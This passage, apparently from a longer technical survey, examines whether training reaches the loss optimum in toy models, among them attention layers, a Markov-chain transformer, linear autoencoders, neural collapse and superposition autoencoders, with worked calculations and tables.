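In their main example, a sequence has two tokens, each a vector of d independent normal random numbers. The target output at each position is a mixture of both tokens, with the mixing weights

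(1 − ω) · softmax(content scores) + ω · A

The content score of tokens i and j is (xᵢ·q\*)(xⱼ·q\*)/d, where q\* is a fixed random vector. The matrix A does not depend on content and gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. The parameter ω sets how much of the task is positional.

The trained layer has one trainable vector q, which provides both the queries and the keys, and it leaves the values unchanged. It adds a fixed position vector u to the first token, subtracts u from the second, then computes scores as the target does, with q in place of q\*. If q points along q\*, the attention weights depend on the tokens' content. If q points along u, each token has a positive score with itself and a negative score with the other, largely regardless of content. Scores of 0.2 and −0.2 would reproduce A almost exactly.

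The loss is the squared error over N training sequences, plus a small penalty on the length of q. Because the training set is finite, the optimum can change as N grows, even for the same task. When N and d are both large, a few averages, most importantly the overlaps of q with q\* and with u, describe each critical point. Cui and colleagues derived a closed set of equations for these averages, solved it numerically and found two minima. Of these two vectors, q overlaps only with u at the positional minimum and only with q\* at the semantic minimum.

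Over a sizeable range of ω, the positional minimum has the lower training loss when N/d is below a threshold, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above it. This is probably because the layer already contains u, whereas q\* has d unknown components that must be estimated from the data. As ω increases, the content has less influence on the target, so the threshold rises.

Cui and colleagues also trained a linear baseline, which mixes the two tokens using four weights that are the same for every sequence. Its best weights are the average of the target's weights, which at ω = 0.3 are about 0.57 on the token itself and 0.43 on the other. Below the threshold, this baseline had a lower test error than the attention layer at its global minimum. The attention layer had the lower error only above a second threshold, which was at or above the first in every setting they tried. So with too little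 data, the optimum of the training loss is a poor solution to the task, even compared with other positional solutions.

Gradient descent in 1,000 dimensions agreed well with the predicted losses and overlaps. But these runs started at either u or q\*, close to the minimum being tested, and starting at q\* requires already knowing the answer. From random starts, with the optimiser Adam and two training sequences per dimension, some runs reached one of the two minima and others reached neither. In higher dimensions, runs reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and many reached neither. The experiments therefore confirm that the minima exist, but not that ordinary training reaches the better one.

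The better solution also may not be the global minimum. The equations rest on an unproved assumption about the convergence of a related algorithm, and Cui and colleagues report only that they found no solution with a lower loss. Experiments with separate query and key weights, a trainable value matrix or correlated tokens showed the same switch as the simplest layer, though often at a different threshold.

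### Where the first steps lead

*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) follows stochastic gradient descent from random starts in a closely related model. The model outputs its matrix of attention weights, the length of q is fixed, and every step uses new data, so training set size no longer matters. The loss then depends on only two numbers, the overlaps of q with q\* and with u.

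Both overlaps start at about 1/√d, the usual size for random directions, so training starts close to a saddle of the loss. If the loss curves downwards in both directions, both overlaps grow exponentially at first, each at a rate set by the curvature in its direction. The faster-growing overlap largely determines which minimum training reaches, even if the other leads to a lower one.

For one version of the task, the theory predicts that training switches from the semantic to the positional minimum once ω exceeds about 0.64. At ω = 0.67 the semantic minimum is still the global one, but steepest descent from the starting point leads to the positional one. Trained networks therefore switch at a different ω than the global minimum does. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions and 64 runs per setting, the share of runs that ended at the semantic minimum decreased gradually around the predicted value.

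A rough calculation shows why the change is gradual. Suppose that both overlaps start at 1/√d and the positional one grows 20% faster than the semantic one. When the positional overlap reaches 1, the semantic overlap is d^(−1/12), which is 0.56 for d = 1,000 and 0.32 for d = 1,000,000. A start that happens to favour q\* can therefore still change the outcome.

For other settings, the semantic minimum is the only minimum, but training first moves q at right angles to it. The overlap with u grows, and training stalls on a nearly flat stretch of the loss, where q points along u, before q turns towards q\*. Stopping on this stretch would be misleading, as with Bal's half-trained autoencoders, because the layer still attends by position there.

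Even the abrupt switch between minima depends on the form of the target. Arnaboldi and colleagues describe a variant in which the target's positional information is inside the softmax, and the global minimum moves smoothly from semantic to positional as ω grows.

### A chain of two symbols

In a simpler task, one can calculate both the best loss and the loss at which training gets stuck. The data are sequences of 0s and 1s from a two-state Markov chain, so the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. A 0 is followed by a 1 with probability s₀, and a 1 by a 0 with probability s₁. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) analysed a transformer that predicts the next symbol using one attention layer and one feed-forward layer.

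The lowest possible cross-entropy is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the last one:

(s₁h(s₀) + s₀h(s₁)) / (s₀ + s₁), where h(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

The lowest loss a model can reach if it ignores the last symbol is h(s₀/(s₀ + s₁)), which it gets by always predicting a 1 with probability s₀/(s₀ + s₁), the overall frequency of 1s. If both switching probabilities are 0.8, this loss is 0.693 nats (units of the natural logarithm), compared with 0.500 for the best predictor.

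Makkuva and colleagues constructed weights that implement the best predictor without using attention. A residual connection carries the last symbol past the attention layer, and the feed-forward layer converts it into a prediction. Trained networks that reached the optimum did much the same. With s₀ = 0.2 and s₁ = 0.3, attention contributed only about 1% of the size of the vector passed to the feed-forward layer.

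Whether the worse predictor is a local minimum depends on weight tying, the common practice of using the same weights to read in a symbol and to score it as a prediction. Makkuva and colleagues proved that a tied model has a local minimum with the worse predictor's loss if s₀ + s₁ is greater than 1. If the weights are untied, the same point becomes a saddle, which training can leave. (If the sum is exactly 1, successive symbols are independent and the two losses are equal.)

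The reason is easiest to see in a reduced model from their follow-up paper, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), *Local to Global*. The weight matrices of trained networks had a very simple structure, so the team replaced them by two numbers, an embedding size e and a feed-forward weight w, and left out attention. If the last symbol is x, the log-odds that the next one is a 1 are

e²(1 + 2w|w|)x + b

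where b is a bias that always takes its best value. The embedding enters as a square because the tied weights use it twice. To match the chain, the coefficient of x has to equal

ln[(1 − s₀)(1 − s₁) / (s₀s₁)]

| Both switching probabilities | Loss of best predictor | Loss when ignoring the last symbol | Coefficient needed | Where small random starts end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.693 | +2.77 | Global minimum |
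| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −2.77 | Local minimum |

The two chains are equally predictable, but one tends to repeat its last symbol and the other tends to switch. Predicting the switching chain requires a negative coefficient, but near w = 0 the coefficient is roughly e², which cannot be negative. Any small increase in e from zero makes the model predict repetition and raises the loss, so training drives e back to zero, where the model's predictions do not depend on its input. Untying the weights replaces e² with the product of two separate numbers, which can be negative.

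In the reduced model, the local minima are exactly the points with

e = 0 and (s₀ + s₁ − 1)(1 + 2w|w|) > 0

They therefore also exist when the sum is below 1, but only for w below −0.71, far from the usual small starting weights.

Makkuva and colleagues also worked out which starting points lead to which minimum, assuming very small training steps. When the sum is above 1, every start with w ≥ 0 ends at a local minimum, because w cannot cross zero. From a slightly negative w, training reaches the global minimum only if the embedding e starts out large. At w = −0.1, for example, |e| must exceed 1.21.

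The full transformer behaved the same way. With s₀ = 0.5, s₁ = 0.8 and tied weights, it ended at the loss of the worse predictor (0.666 instead of 0.619), even with the best settings from a search over training and architecture options. It predicted the same probability of a 1 whatever came before. The output weights had shrunk to a length of about 0.01, so the prediction depended almost entirely on the bias. The transformer reached the global minimum with untied weights, and also with tied weights when they started in the region suggested by the reduced model, with larger embeddings and negative weights in the second feed-forward matrix.

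This is a very clear case of training failing to reach the optimum, but it may matter little for large models. Even with tied weights, the loss of transformers with two or more layers stayed at the worse predictor's level for a while and then dropped to the optimum.

Extra layers did not help on a second task, in which each symbol depends on the one two places before it. The transformer learned only the overall symbol frequencies, with or without weight tying and even when s₀ + s₁ was below 1. It did learn the task when its attention was restricted to a window of recent symbols, up to about 50 for a single layer. A longer window contains all the information in a shorter one, so the failure probably comes from training, though nobody has shown that these runs ended at a local minimum.

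### Finding the token that matters

Attention is useless in the two-symbol chain, because the relevant symbol is always the last one. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, chose a task in which the relevant token can be anywhere. A sequence has L random vectors, and one of them, at a random position J, determines the output:

Y = X_J·v\* + noise

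The relevant vector has a mean of √(d/2)·k\*, while all others have a mean of zero. The directions k\* and v\* have length 1, are perpendicular and stay the same for all sequences. A layer can therefore use k\* to find the relevant token and v\* to read the answer from it. With λ setting how sharply the weights respond to the scores, its prediction is

Σⱼ softmax(λX·k\*)ⱼ (Xⱼ·v\*)

For d = 400, the relevant token scores about 14 along k\*, while the others score around 0, give or take 1. With ten tokens and λ = 1, the softmax typically gives the nine irrelevant tokens a combined weight of about 1 in 100,000.

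To simplify the mathematics, Marion and colleagues replaced the softmax with the function erf, which is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The relevant token's weight is then close to 1. The other weights are small and equally likely to be positive or negative, so their contributions partly cancel. If L is much smaller than d and λ shrinks at a suitable rate as d grows, this predictor's loss approaches the noise variance, which no predictor can beat.

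Linear regression does far worse than the attention predictor because it must give each position a fixed weight. In one of the training settings (d = 400, ten tokens, λ = 0.1, no noise, and a variance of 1/2 for the relevant token), the formulas give a loss of 0.11 for the attention predictor and 0.47 for the best linear one. Always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.50.

Marion and colleagues proved that gradient descent recovers k\* and v\*, up to a change of sign in both that leaves the predictions unchanged. The proof covers almost every starting point where the two trained vectors are perpendicular to each other and each is perpendicular to the other's target. Choosing such a starting point requires knowing the targets, but random vectors in many dimensions nearly meet these conditions.

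In the experiments, 30 runs from random starts also found the right directions when λ decreased during training. With a constant λ, training did not find them reliably. The schedule for λ, which is not part of the loss, can therefore affect whether training reaches the optimum. The weights of a full transformer layer trained on the task also lined up with k\* and v\*.

The choice of erf leaves open how much the softmax matters. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) compares softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights. With unlimited data, softmax attention reaches the lowest possible loss on this task, while linear attention does not. With a finite training set, softmax attention no longer matches the best possible predictor, but it still consistently beats linear attention.

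### Attention and belief updating

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied a task in which every token adds a little information, unlike single-location regression, where one token contains all of it. A hidden process has three states and moves to each of the other two with probability s at every step. It produces one of three tokens, and each state favours a different one. To predict the next token optimally, an observer must track the probabilities of the three states, together called a belief, and update them by Bayes' rule after every token. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) had already found that the internal vectors of trained transformers encode such beliefs linearly.

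Exact updating works through the sequence one token at a time, while a single attention layer looks at all tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore wrote down a simpler rule. Start from the long-run probability of each state, then add the correction that each past token would justify if it were the only one observed. A token's influence shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3s per step, so the correction for a token n places back is proportional to

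(1 − 3s)ⁿ

This determines the weights. Attention to earlier tokens must fall by the same factor with each step back, whatever the tokens are, and the value vectors for the three tokens must point to the corners of a triangle.

For example, if s = 0.15 and each state produces its favoured token 60% of the time, the factor is 0.55. After two identical tokens, the rule gives the corresponding state a probability of 0.747, while exact updating gives 0.735. After a long run of the same token, the probabilities are 0.926 and 0.818. The gap grows because the rule counts overlapping evidence more than once, and the next feed-forward layer has to correct it.

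In a transformer trained with these settings, attention fell with distance and the value vectors formed a triangle, both as predicted. The vectors after the feed-forward layer closely matched the exact beliefs. The simple rule fitted best when states produced their favoured token between 20% and 60% of the time. A token carries no information when that rate is one third, and adding up corrections is nearly exact when each token carries little information, so one would expect the rule to work in this range.

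Piotrowski and colleagues assumed the rule, rather than deriving it by minimising the loss, after noticing that attention in trained networks fell by about 1 − 3s per step. The rule's match with this decay is therefore weak evidence. They also left open why gradient descent arrives at these weights.

Processes with s above 1/3 provide a better test. For these, 1 − 3s is negative, so a token counts for a state at one distance and against it at the next. (The two-symbol chain has the same property when its switching probabilities add up to more than 1.) Softmax weights cannot be negative, so one set of attention weights, known as a head, cannot produce this alternation. Two heads can, if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one head covers even distances while the other covers odd ones. Transformers with one head performed worse on such data, and those with two heads converged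 to the predicted arrangement. The one-head architecture cannot represent this kind of solution, whereas the tied transformer on the two-symbol chain could represent a better solution than the one where it got stuck.

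## Models in which every minimum is a global minimum

The tied transformer on the two-symbol chain got stuck because its loss has a local minimum that is not global. For a few models, researchers have proved that every local minimum is global. Such a proof gives a reason to expect training to reach a global minimum, even before anyone trains a network.

### Linear autoencoders

The classic case is the linear autoencoder, which resembles the toy autoencoder without its ReLU and bias but has separate matrices for squeezing and expanding:

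x′ = ABx

*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) describes every critical point of the squared error of a linear autoencoder, in which a matrix B maps n inputs to m dimensions and a matrix A maps them back. The principal components of the data are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. If all the variances are positive and different, a network at a critical point reproduces some set of these components exactly and discards the rest, and its loss is the total variance of the discarded components. The critical points that keep the m components with the largest variances are minima, and all others are saddles.

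For variances of 3, 2 and 1 and one hidden dimension, the critical points are:

| Component kept | Loss | Type | Way down |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | Global minimum | None |
| Second | 4 | Saddle | Turn towards the first |
| Third | 5 | Saddle | Turn towards the first or second |
| None | 6 | Saddle | Start to represent any component |

Turning the kept direction from the second component towards the first by an angle φ changes the loss to 4 − sin²φ, which falls steadily from 4 to 3 as φ increases to 90°. Turning it towards the third component instead raises the loss to 4 + sin²φ. With 100 inputs and ten hidden dimensions, only one of the about 17 trillion possible sets of ten components is a minimum.

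The optimum determines which principal components the network keeps, but not how individual neurons represent them. Replacing A with AC⁻¹ and B with CB, for any invertible matrix C, leaves the output unchanged. Baldi and Hornik expected C to look random after training, which would explain why earlier simulations had not revealed the link to principal components. A penalty on the squared weights removes part of this freedom. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) proves that the individual principal directions can then be recovered from A.

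Even without bad minima, training can be slow. In a related paper, Baldi pointed out that lower saddles have fewer directions of escape, as in the table. Near the second component's saddle, the speed of escape is roughly proportional to the difference between the first two variances. If these were 3 and 2.99 instead of 3 and 2, escape would take about 100 times as long. A run that stopped before escaping would have a loss only 0.01 above the minimum, but its direction would be at right angles to the best one.

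Depth can make the saddles flatter. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum of a linear network is global, whatever its depth, but that networks with three or more layers of weights can have saddles with no downward curvature. For example, with one weight per layer, the two-layer loss (1 − ab)² curves downwards in one direction at a = b = 0, while the three-layer loss (1 − abc)² has no curvature at zero. If all weights start at the same small positive value, making that value ten times smaller adds only a fixed delay to training the two-layer network, but makes training the three-layer network take about ten times as long.

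Baldi and Hornik's result also depends on A and B being separate. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) shows that tied weights, which the toy autoencoder has, can create local minima that are not global. Suppose the variances are 3, 2 and 0, and the network's only arrow points along the third direction, in which the data never vary. The output is then always zero and the loss is 5. Tilting the arrow slightly towards the first component lets the network reproduce a little of it, but also produces a false output along the third direction. If the arrow's squared length is above 2, the false output adds more error than the tilt removes, so the loss rises. With separate matrices, the same point would be a saddle. Directions with zero variance are common in practice, because they always exist when there are fewer training examples than input dimensions.

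### Neural collapse

The best-known trained structure with a similar explanation appears in the last layer of image classifiers. This layer computes the scores Wh + b, where h is the vector that the earlier layers produce for an image and row wₖ of W gives the score of class k. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of classifier on seven datasets with equally many examples per class. They continued training after the networks classified practically every training image correctly, and saw the last layer approach a simple pattern:

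- All training images of a class have the same h.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
- Each row wₖ points along the mean of its class.
- The network chooses the class with the nearest mean.

With K classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/(K − 1), the lowest value that all pairs can share. If K unit vectors all have cosine c with each other, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This cannot be negative, so c cannot be less than −1/(K − 1). Three class means therefore form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle between any two means is about 96°.

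To explain this pattern, *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) introduced a model that treats every h as a free variable, as if the earlier layers could place each training image anywhere. (The "features" in the name are the vectors h, not properties of the input.) Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed it with the loss

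L = average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

where H contains the vectors of all training images and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Without the penalties, the cross-entropy could approach zero as W and H grew, so the loss would have no minimum.

Both parts of the pattern lower this loss. For given W and b, the loss on one image is a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function of its h, and its single lowest point is the same for every image in the same class. The equal angles increase the correct class's lead. If every arrow has length 1, the correct score exceeds each of the others by K/(K − 1), compared with 1 for perpendicular arrows. This makes the lead 50% larger for three classes and 11% larger for ten, but only 0.1% larger for 1,000.

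Zhu and colleagues proved that every global minimum has the collapsed form if the classes are balanced and h has at least K dimensions. If h has more than K dimensions, every other critical point is a saddle with downward curvature in some direction, so gradient descent from random weights reaches a global minimum with probability 1. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) proves a similar result for squared error. These results resemble Baldi and Hornik's because a model with free vectors is equivalent to a two-layer linear network in which every image has its own input.

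In this model, then, local minima cannot prevent training from reaching the global minimum. But the model assumes that each h can move independently and that H is penalised directly, and neither is true of a real network. Training a real network might also stop too early. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data, and the collapse continued long after the training error had practically vanished. A network that stopped training as soon as the error vanished would have only part of the pattern.

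Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers with three different optimisers, and all the classifiers approached collapse, as one would expect if the shape of the loss causes it. Collapse also appeared when the labels were random, so it does not show that a network has learned anything about the images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on training images did not extend to test images, and that in several settings stronger collapse coincided with worse test performance.

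### Unbalanced classes

A harder test for the model is to predict a pattern that nobody has seen yet. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) computes the optimum when common classes have R times as many training examples as rare ones. It replaces the penalties with limits on the average squared lengths of the wₖ and h, then converts the problem into a convex one, which a computer can solve without getting stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

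As R grew, the rows of W for the rare classes moved closer together, and above a threshold they were identical. For any input, the network then gives all the rare classes the same probability. Fang and colleagues called this minority collapse. They proved it only in the limit of infinite R, so the evidence for a finite threshold is numerical.

The optimum merges the rare classes because telling them apart hardly affects the average loss. With seven common classes, three rare ones and R = 100, only 0.4% of the examples belong to rare classes. Guessing among the three adds ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, to the loss on each of those examples, but only 0.005 to the average. Separating them would use some of the limited length, which can lower the loss more when used for the common classes. A narrow toy autoencoder drops rare features for a similar reason, although its limit is on the number of dimensions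 rather than on length.

Fang and colleagues then found minority collapse in two types of image classifier, each trained on two datasets. For one type, the predicted threshold agreed closely with the measured one. This agreement is better evidence than the match for balanced classes, because the prediction came first. It also supports the view that the networks minimise their loss even where the result is a bad classifier. At R = 1,000, accuracy on the rare classes fell, although the networks had as many examples of those classes as before and only the number of examples of the common classes had grown.

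### When more than one layer is explicit

The unconstrained features model keeps only the last layer and replaces the others with free vectors. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, kept the last L layers, with ReLUs between them, and used squared error. They constructed solutions with a lower loss than full collapse for L = 3 with at least ten classes, and for L ≥ 4 with at least six classes.

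The cause is the penalty on the weights, and Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, analysed it in a simpler model with cross-entropy and no ReLUs. The scores are then a product of L weight matrices and H. If the matrix of scores has singular values sᵢ (its strengths along perpendicular directions), the smallest penalty that can produce it is proportional to

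Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/(L + 1))

As L grows, every nonzero term approaches 1, so the penalty increasingly depends on how many dimensions the scores use. Collapse uses K − 1. Garrod and Keating compared it with a solution that divides the classes into pairs and places the two members of each pair in opposite directions, like the antipodal pairs of the toy autoencoder. This takes only K/2 dimensions. At equal scale, the correct class leads every other class by at least as much as it does under collapse. For ten classes, the penalties compare as follows:

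| Explicit layers L | Penalty for collapse | Penalty for opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 |
| Very many | 9 | 5 |

Pairs have a higher loss than collapse when there is one layer, as Zhu and colleagues' theorem would suggest. With two or more layers they have a lower loss, so collapse is not the optimum, even in the last layer.

Training still often leads to collapse. With four layers and ten classes, Súkeník and colleagues found that narrow networks tended to reach solutions with fewer dimensions. As width increased, training more often ended at full collapse, which has a higher loss. Weak weight decay also made collapse more likely. When they applied standard weight decay to all layers on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, they had to set it to 0.08 to get clearly fewer dimensions, whereas Papyan and colleagues had used 0.0005.

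Garrod and Keating proved that, if the penalties are weak, some collapsed solutions are critical points without any downward curvature, so training can end there. They also showed that in wide networks the collapsed solutions form a family with more dimensions than the better solutions. They consider this only a heuristic explanation of why training finds collapse so often, and expect a full explanation to involve the starting weights and the course of training.

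The one-layer model predicts the right pattern, but that pattern is no longer optimal when the model includes more of the network. A proof that training reaches the optimum of a simplified model therefore does not show that the real network has its structure because that structure is optimal. Súkeník and colleagues did prove, however, that giving all images of a class the same last-layer vector is still optimal in the deeper model. None of their trained networks deviated from this.

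### Residual networks and language models

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) analyses whole networks with real inputs instead of free vectors. In these networks, each block adds a correction to its input, and a normalisation step fixes the length of the result. If the classes are balanced and there are enough blocks, every global minimum is close to collapse, and it gets closer as the network gets deeper.

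A rough calculation shows why the pressure towards fewer dimensions goes away. If each of L blocks makes 1/L of the required change, the squares of their weights add up to about L × (1/L)² = 1/L. In a very deep network, the penalty on the earlier layers is negligible, which leaves a one-layer model with a penalty on the last layer only. In blocks with two weight matrices, the change is a product of the two, so each matrix shrinks only as 1/√L and the total penalty stays constant. For these blocks, the theorem requires weight decay that weakens with depth.

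The theorem describes only the optima, so these networks could still have bad local minima. In experiments on image and language data, collapse did increase with depth.

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) looks for the same pattern in language models, and Súkeník and colleagues list language modelling among the areas where researchers have found similar structures. Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class per token. Exact collapse is impossible in a typical language model because equal angles between 50,000 tokens would require 49,999 dimensions, far more than the model has.

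The other assumptions also fail for language models. Some tokens are far more frequent than others. The 2025 theorem on collapse in transformers assumes that identical contexts always have the same label, but in language the same context can have several continuations. The theorems therefore do not explain how a language model arranges its tokens, even if the arrangement partly resembles collapse.

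## Toy networks that training leaves away from the optimum

Baldi and Hornik proved that every local minimum of a linear autoencoder's loss is a global minimum. The toy autoencoder, which has a ReLU and tied weights, has no such guarantee. Even with six features and two dimensions, training can settle on a pentagon that leaves one feature out, although a hexagon with all six has a lower loss.

Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and others analyse this case in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their data are extremely sparse, so that every input has exactly one active feature, with a random strength between 0 and 1. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points, and catalogued 18 families of critical points without claiming that the list is complete. The hexagon has a loss of 0.0482.

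In a pentagon, the sixth feature has no arrow, so its output depends only on its bias. If that bias is negative, the output is always zero and the loss is 0.0687. The best positive bias is 1/12, the feature's average over all inputs, which gives a loss of 0.0618.

### Why a pentagon can be more probable than a hexagon

Chen, Lau and colleagues compared gradient descent, which follows a single path through the possible weights, with Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability. That probability is higher for weights that fit the training examples well and, in this study, for small weights. The probability of a pentagon is the total for all settings close to a pentagon, so it depends on both the pentagon's loss and how many nearby settings fit almost as well.

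The local learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the number of such nearby weights shrinks as the data grow. Suppose that the loss curves upwards in d directions around a solution and is flat in all others. With D training examples, other weights fit almost equally well if they are within a distance of about 1/√D in each curved direction. The volume of this region is proportional to D^(−d/2), and its negative logarithm grows as (d/2) log D. In this simple case, λ is d/2. The negative logarithm of a solution's probability, called its free energy, is then roughly

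F = D·L + λ log D + c

where L is the loss and c is a constant that mostly reflects the preference for small weights. The solution with the lowest F is the most probable.

The network has 18 adjustable numbers, 12 for the arrows and six biases. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves 17 directions. The loss of the hexagon rises in all 17. In a pentagon with a negative spare bias, small changes to that bias and to the two coordinates of the sixth arrow have no effect, so only 14 directions count. The formula gives these values:

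| Arrangement | Loss | λ | F with 300 examples | F with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, negative spare bias | 0.0687 | 7 | 64.2 | 120.7 |
| Pentagon, positive spare bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 70.6 | 124.1 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 69.3 | 113.3 |

With 300 examples, the simpler pentagon is about 170 times as probable as the hexagon, even though its loss is higher. The hexagon needs precise values for three more numbers, and 300 examples are too few for its better fit to make up for that. The two are equally probable at 601 examples, and at 1,000 the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable. In weights sampled from the Bayesian distribution, the hexagon replaced the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction. Below about 400 examples, the samples were harder to classify, and the formula is less reliable because it is accurate only for large D.

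The team trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, enough to make the hexagon far more probable, but never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Networks did move between arrangements with four arrows, from four arrows to a pentagon, and from a negative to a positive spare bias. Each of these moves lowered the loss and raised the estimated λ.

Chen, Lau and colleagues suggest that every such move in training has a Bayesian counterpart. They don't expect every Bayesian move to have a counterpart in training, because gradient descent may have to cross a barrier of higher loss to get from one solution to another, while Bayesian learning compares the two directly. The learning coefficient therefore explains why a worse solution can be more probable, but not why gradient descent stays at that solution.

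A rough calculation suggests that, when the spare bias is positive, the barrier is a rise in loss while the sixth feature's arrow is short. Adding a short arrow of squared length a to the pentagon reduces the squared error by about 0.58a when the sixth feature is active. But each of the other five features now disturbs the sixth output, which adds about 1.14a in total over the five cases. All six cases are equally common, so the loss rises, although a full-length sixth arrow in a hexagon would lower it. With a negative spare bias, a short enough arrow doesn't change the loss, so there is no gradient to make it grow.

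### How the starting point limits the result

The team did not start training from ordinary random weights. In one experiment, they started 30 runs very close to a four-arrow arrangement so that training would pass through several poor solutions, but fewer than a third moved from one critical point to another. In the other, they started 400 runs from weights sampled from the Bayesian distribution for only 100 examples, which favours simple arrangements. These experiments show that training can stay at a pentagon, but not how often it would end there from an ordinary start.

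Neubauer and Assis reproduced the results and extended them to less sparse data in a post on the forum LessWrong. They trained 4,000 networks, 200 for each combination of ten sparsity levels and two starting arrangements, a hexagon and a noisy set of four arrows. Every input had at least one active feature, and in the sparsest data it had exactly one. There, networks that started with four arrows rarely became hexagons, although the hexagon was the best solution. The same was true when each of the other features had up to a 4% chance of being active. At about 6%, the network with the lowest loss was a pentagon, and at about 19%, the best networks had four arrows.

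Their hexagon differed from the one in the table because their active features always had a strength of 1. For such data, a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1 makes no error when one feature is active. The feature's own readout is 2 − 1 = 1, and each neighbour's is 1 − 1 = 0. If strengths vary between 0 and 1, the same hexagon has a loss of 0.083, which is worse than either pentagon. This change in the data is enough to explain the difference, though Neubauer and Assis report another explanation, that the hexagon lies on a boundary where the loss formula is not smooth.

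The runs that started with four arrows had higher losses mainly because of dead outputs. If a feature starts with a short arrow and a large negative bias, its output is always zero, so it has no gradient and cannot recover. Hexagons appeared more often in a few trial runs with steps ten times as large. Each step also used the whole training set, so there was no noise from random batches to move a network out of a poor solution. How often training misses the hexagon therefore depends on the starting biases and training settings as well as the shape of the loss.

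The tied transformer on the two-symbol chain also stopped at a critical point with higher loss than the optimum. But a trained network can lack the predicted structure for other reasons: training may have stopped too early, several optima may be equally good, or features may share neurons by chance.

### Stopping too early

Unfinished training is clearest in Bal's networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where up to 82% of the features seemed to share dimensions until Bal trained the networks for longer. Bal noticed the problem only because the right answer for these networks is obvious. The other networks in the study had two to eight times as many features as dimensions, so they had to share dimensions or drop features even when fully trained. The same mistake would have been much harder to spot in them.

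Bal's explanation is that a rare feature seldom appears in the training batches, but this may not be the whole reason. If the batch size was the same throughout, each feature appeared about as often in 8,000 steps at p = 0.01 as in 1,500 steps at p = 0.05. Yet training separated all the features in the 8,000 steps and left about 8% sharing dimensions after the 1,500. The number of steps seems to matter as well as the number of examples.

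The exact percentages are uncertain because Bal's capacity formula overestimates the capacity of features with very short arrows. On dense data, it assigns a full dimension to each of a network's 160 features, although the network has only 20 dimensions. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the formula, since the loss also fell to almost zero with longer training.

The networks of Chen, Lau and colleagues often stayed at one stable, regular arrangement for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped, so a flat loss curve does not prove that training has finished.

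### The same loss with different neurons

Training sometimes produces networks with very different structures but equally low loss. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks to recover 512 features from a random 64-dimensional mixture. On average, eight features were active at a time. The networks had a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, twice the number of features.

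The team counted the monosemantic neurons, meaning those that respond to a single feature. They activated each feature on its own and added up each neuron's responses. If one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of a neuron's total, they classed the neuron as monosemantic.

Networks trained with different learning rates had nearly the same loss but very different neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five more had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

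The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried starting all biases near −1. At first no neuron fired and the gradient was zero, so they added a small weight decay to the biases, which moved them towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the networks finished by minimising the loss alone. This produced many monosemantic neurons at every learning rate, with a loss about as low as before.

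The learning rate and the starting biases determined how many neurons were monosemantic. Neither is part of the loss, so minimising the loss does not explain that number, though it could still explain what the networks have in common. In the main experiment, which used 64 input dimensions, every network that started with negative biases ended up with exactly 65 neurons that had positive biases and responded to many features. Networks with 32 and 128 input dimensions had 33 and 130 such neurons. Jermyn and colleagues worked out why the number is close to the number of input dimensions, but not why it is slightly higher.

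Nobody has calculated the lowest possible loss for these networks, so it is uncertain whether any of them is at an optimum. Networks that started with negative biases reached a slightly lower loss when they had more neurons than features, and a slightly higher loss when they had 256 to 512 neurons. An exact calculation might therefore show that one structure has a lower loss, even if the difference is too small to determine which structure training produces.

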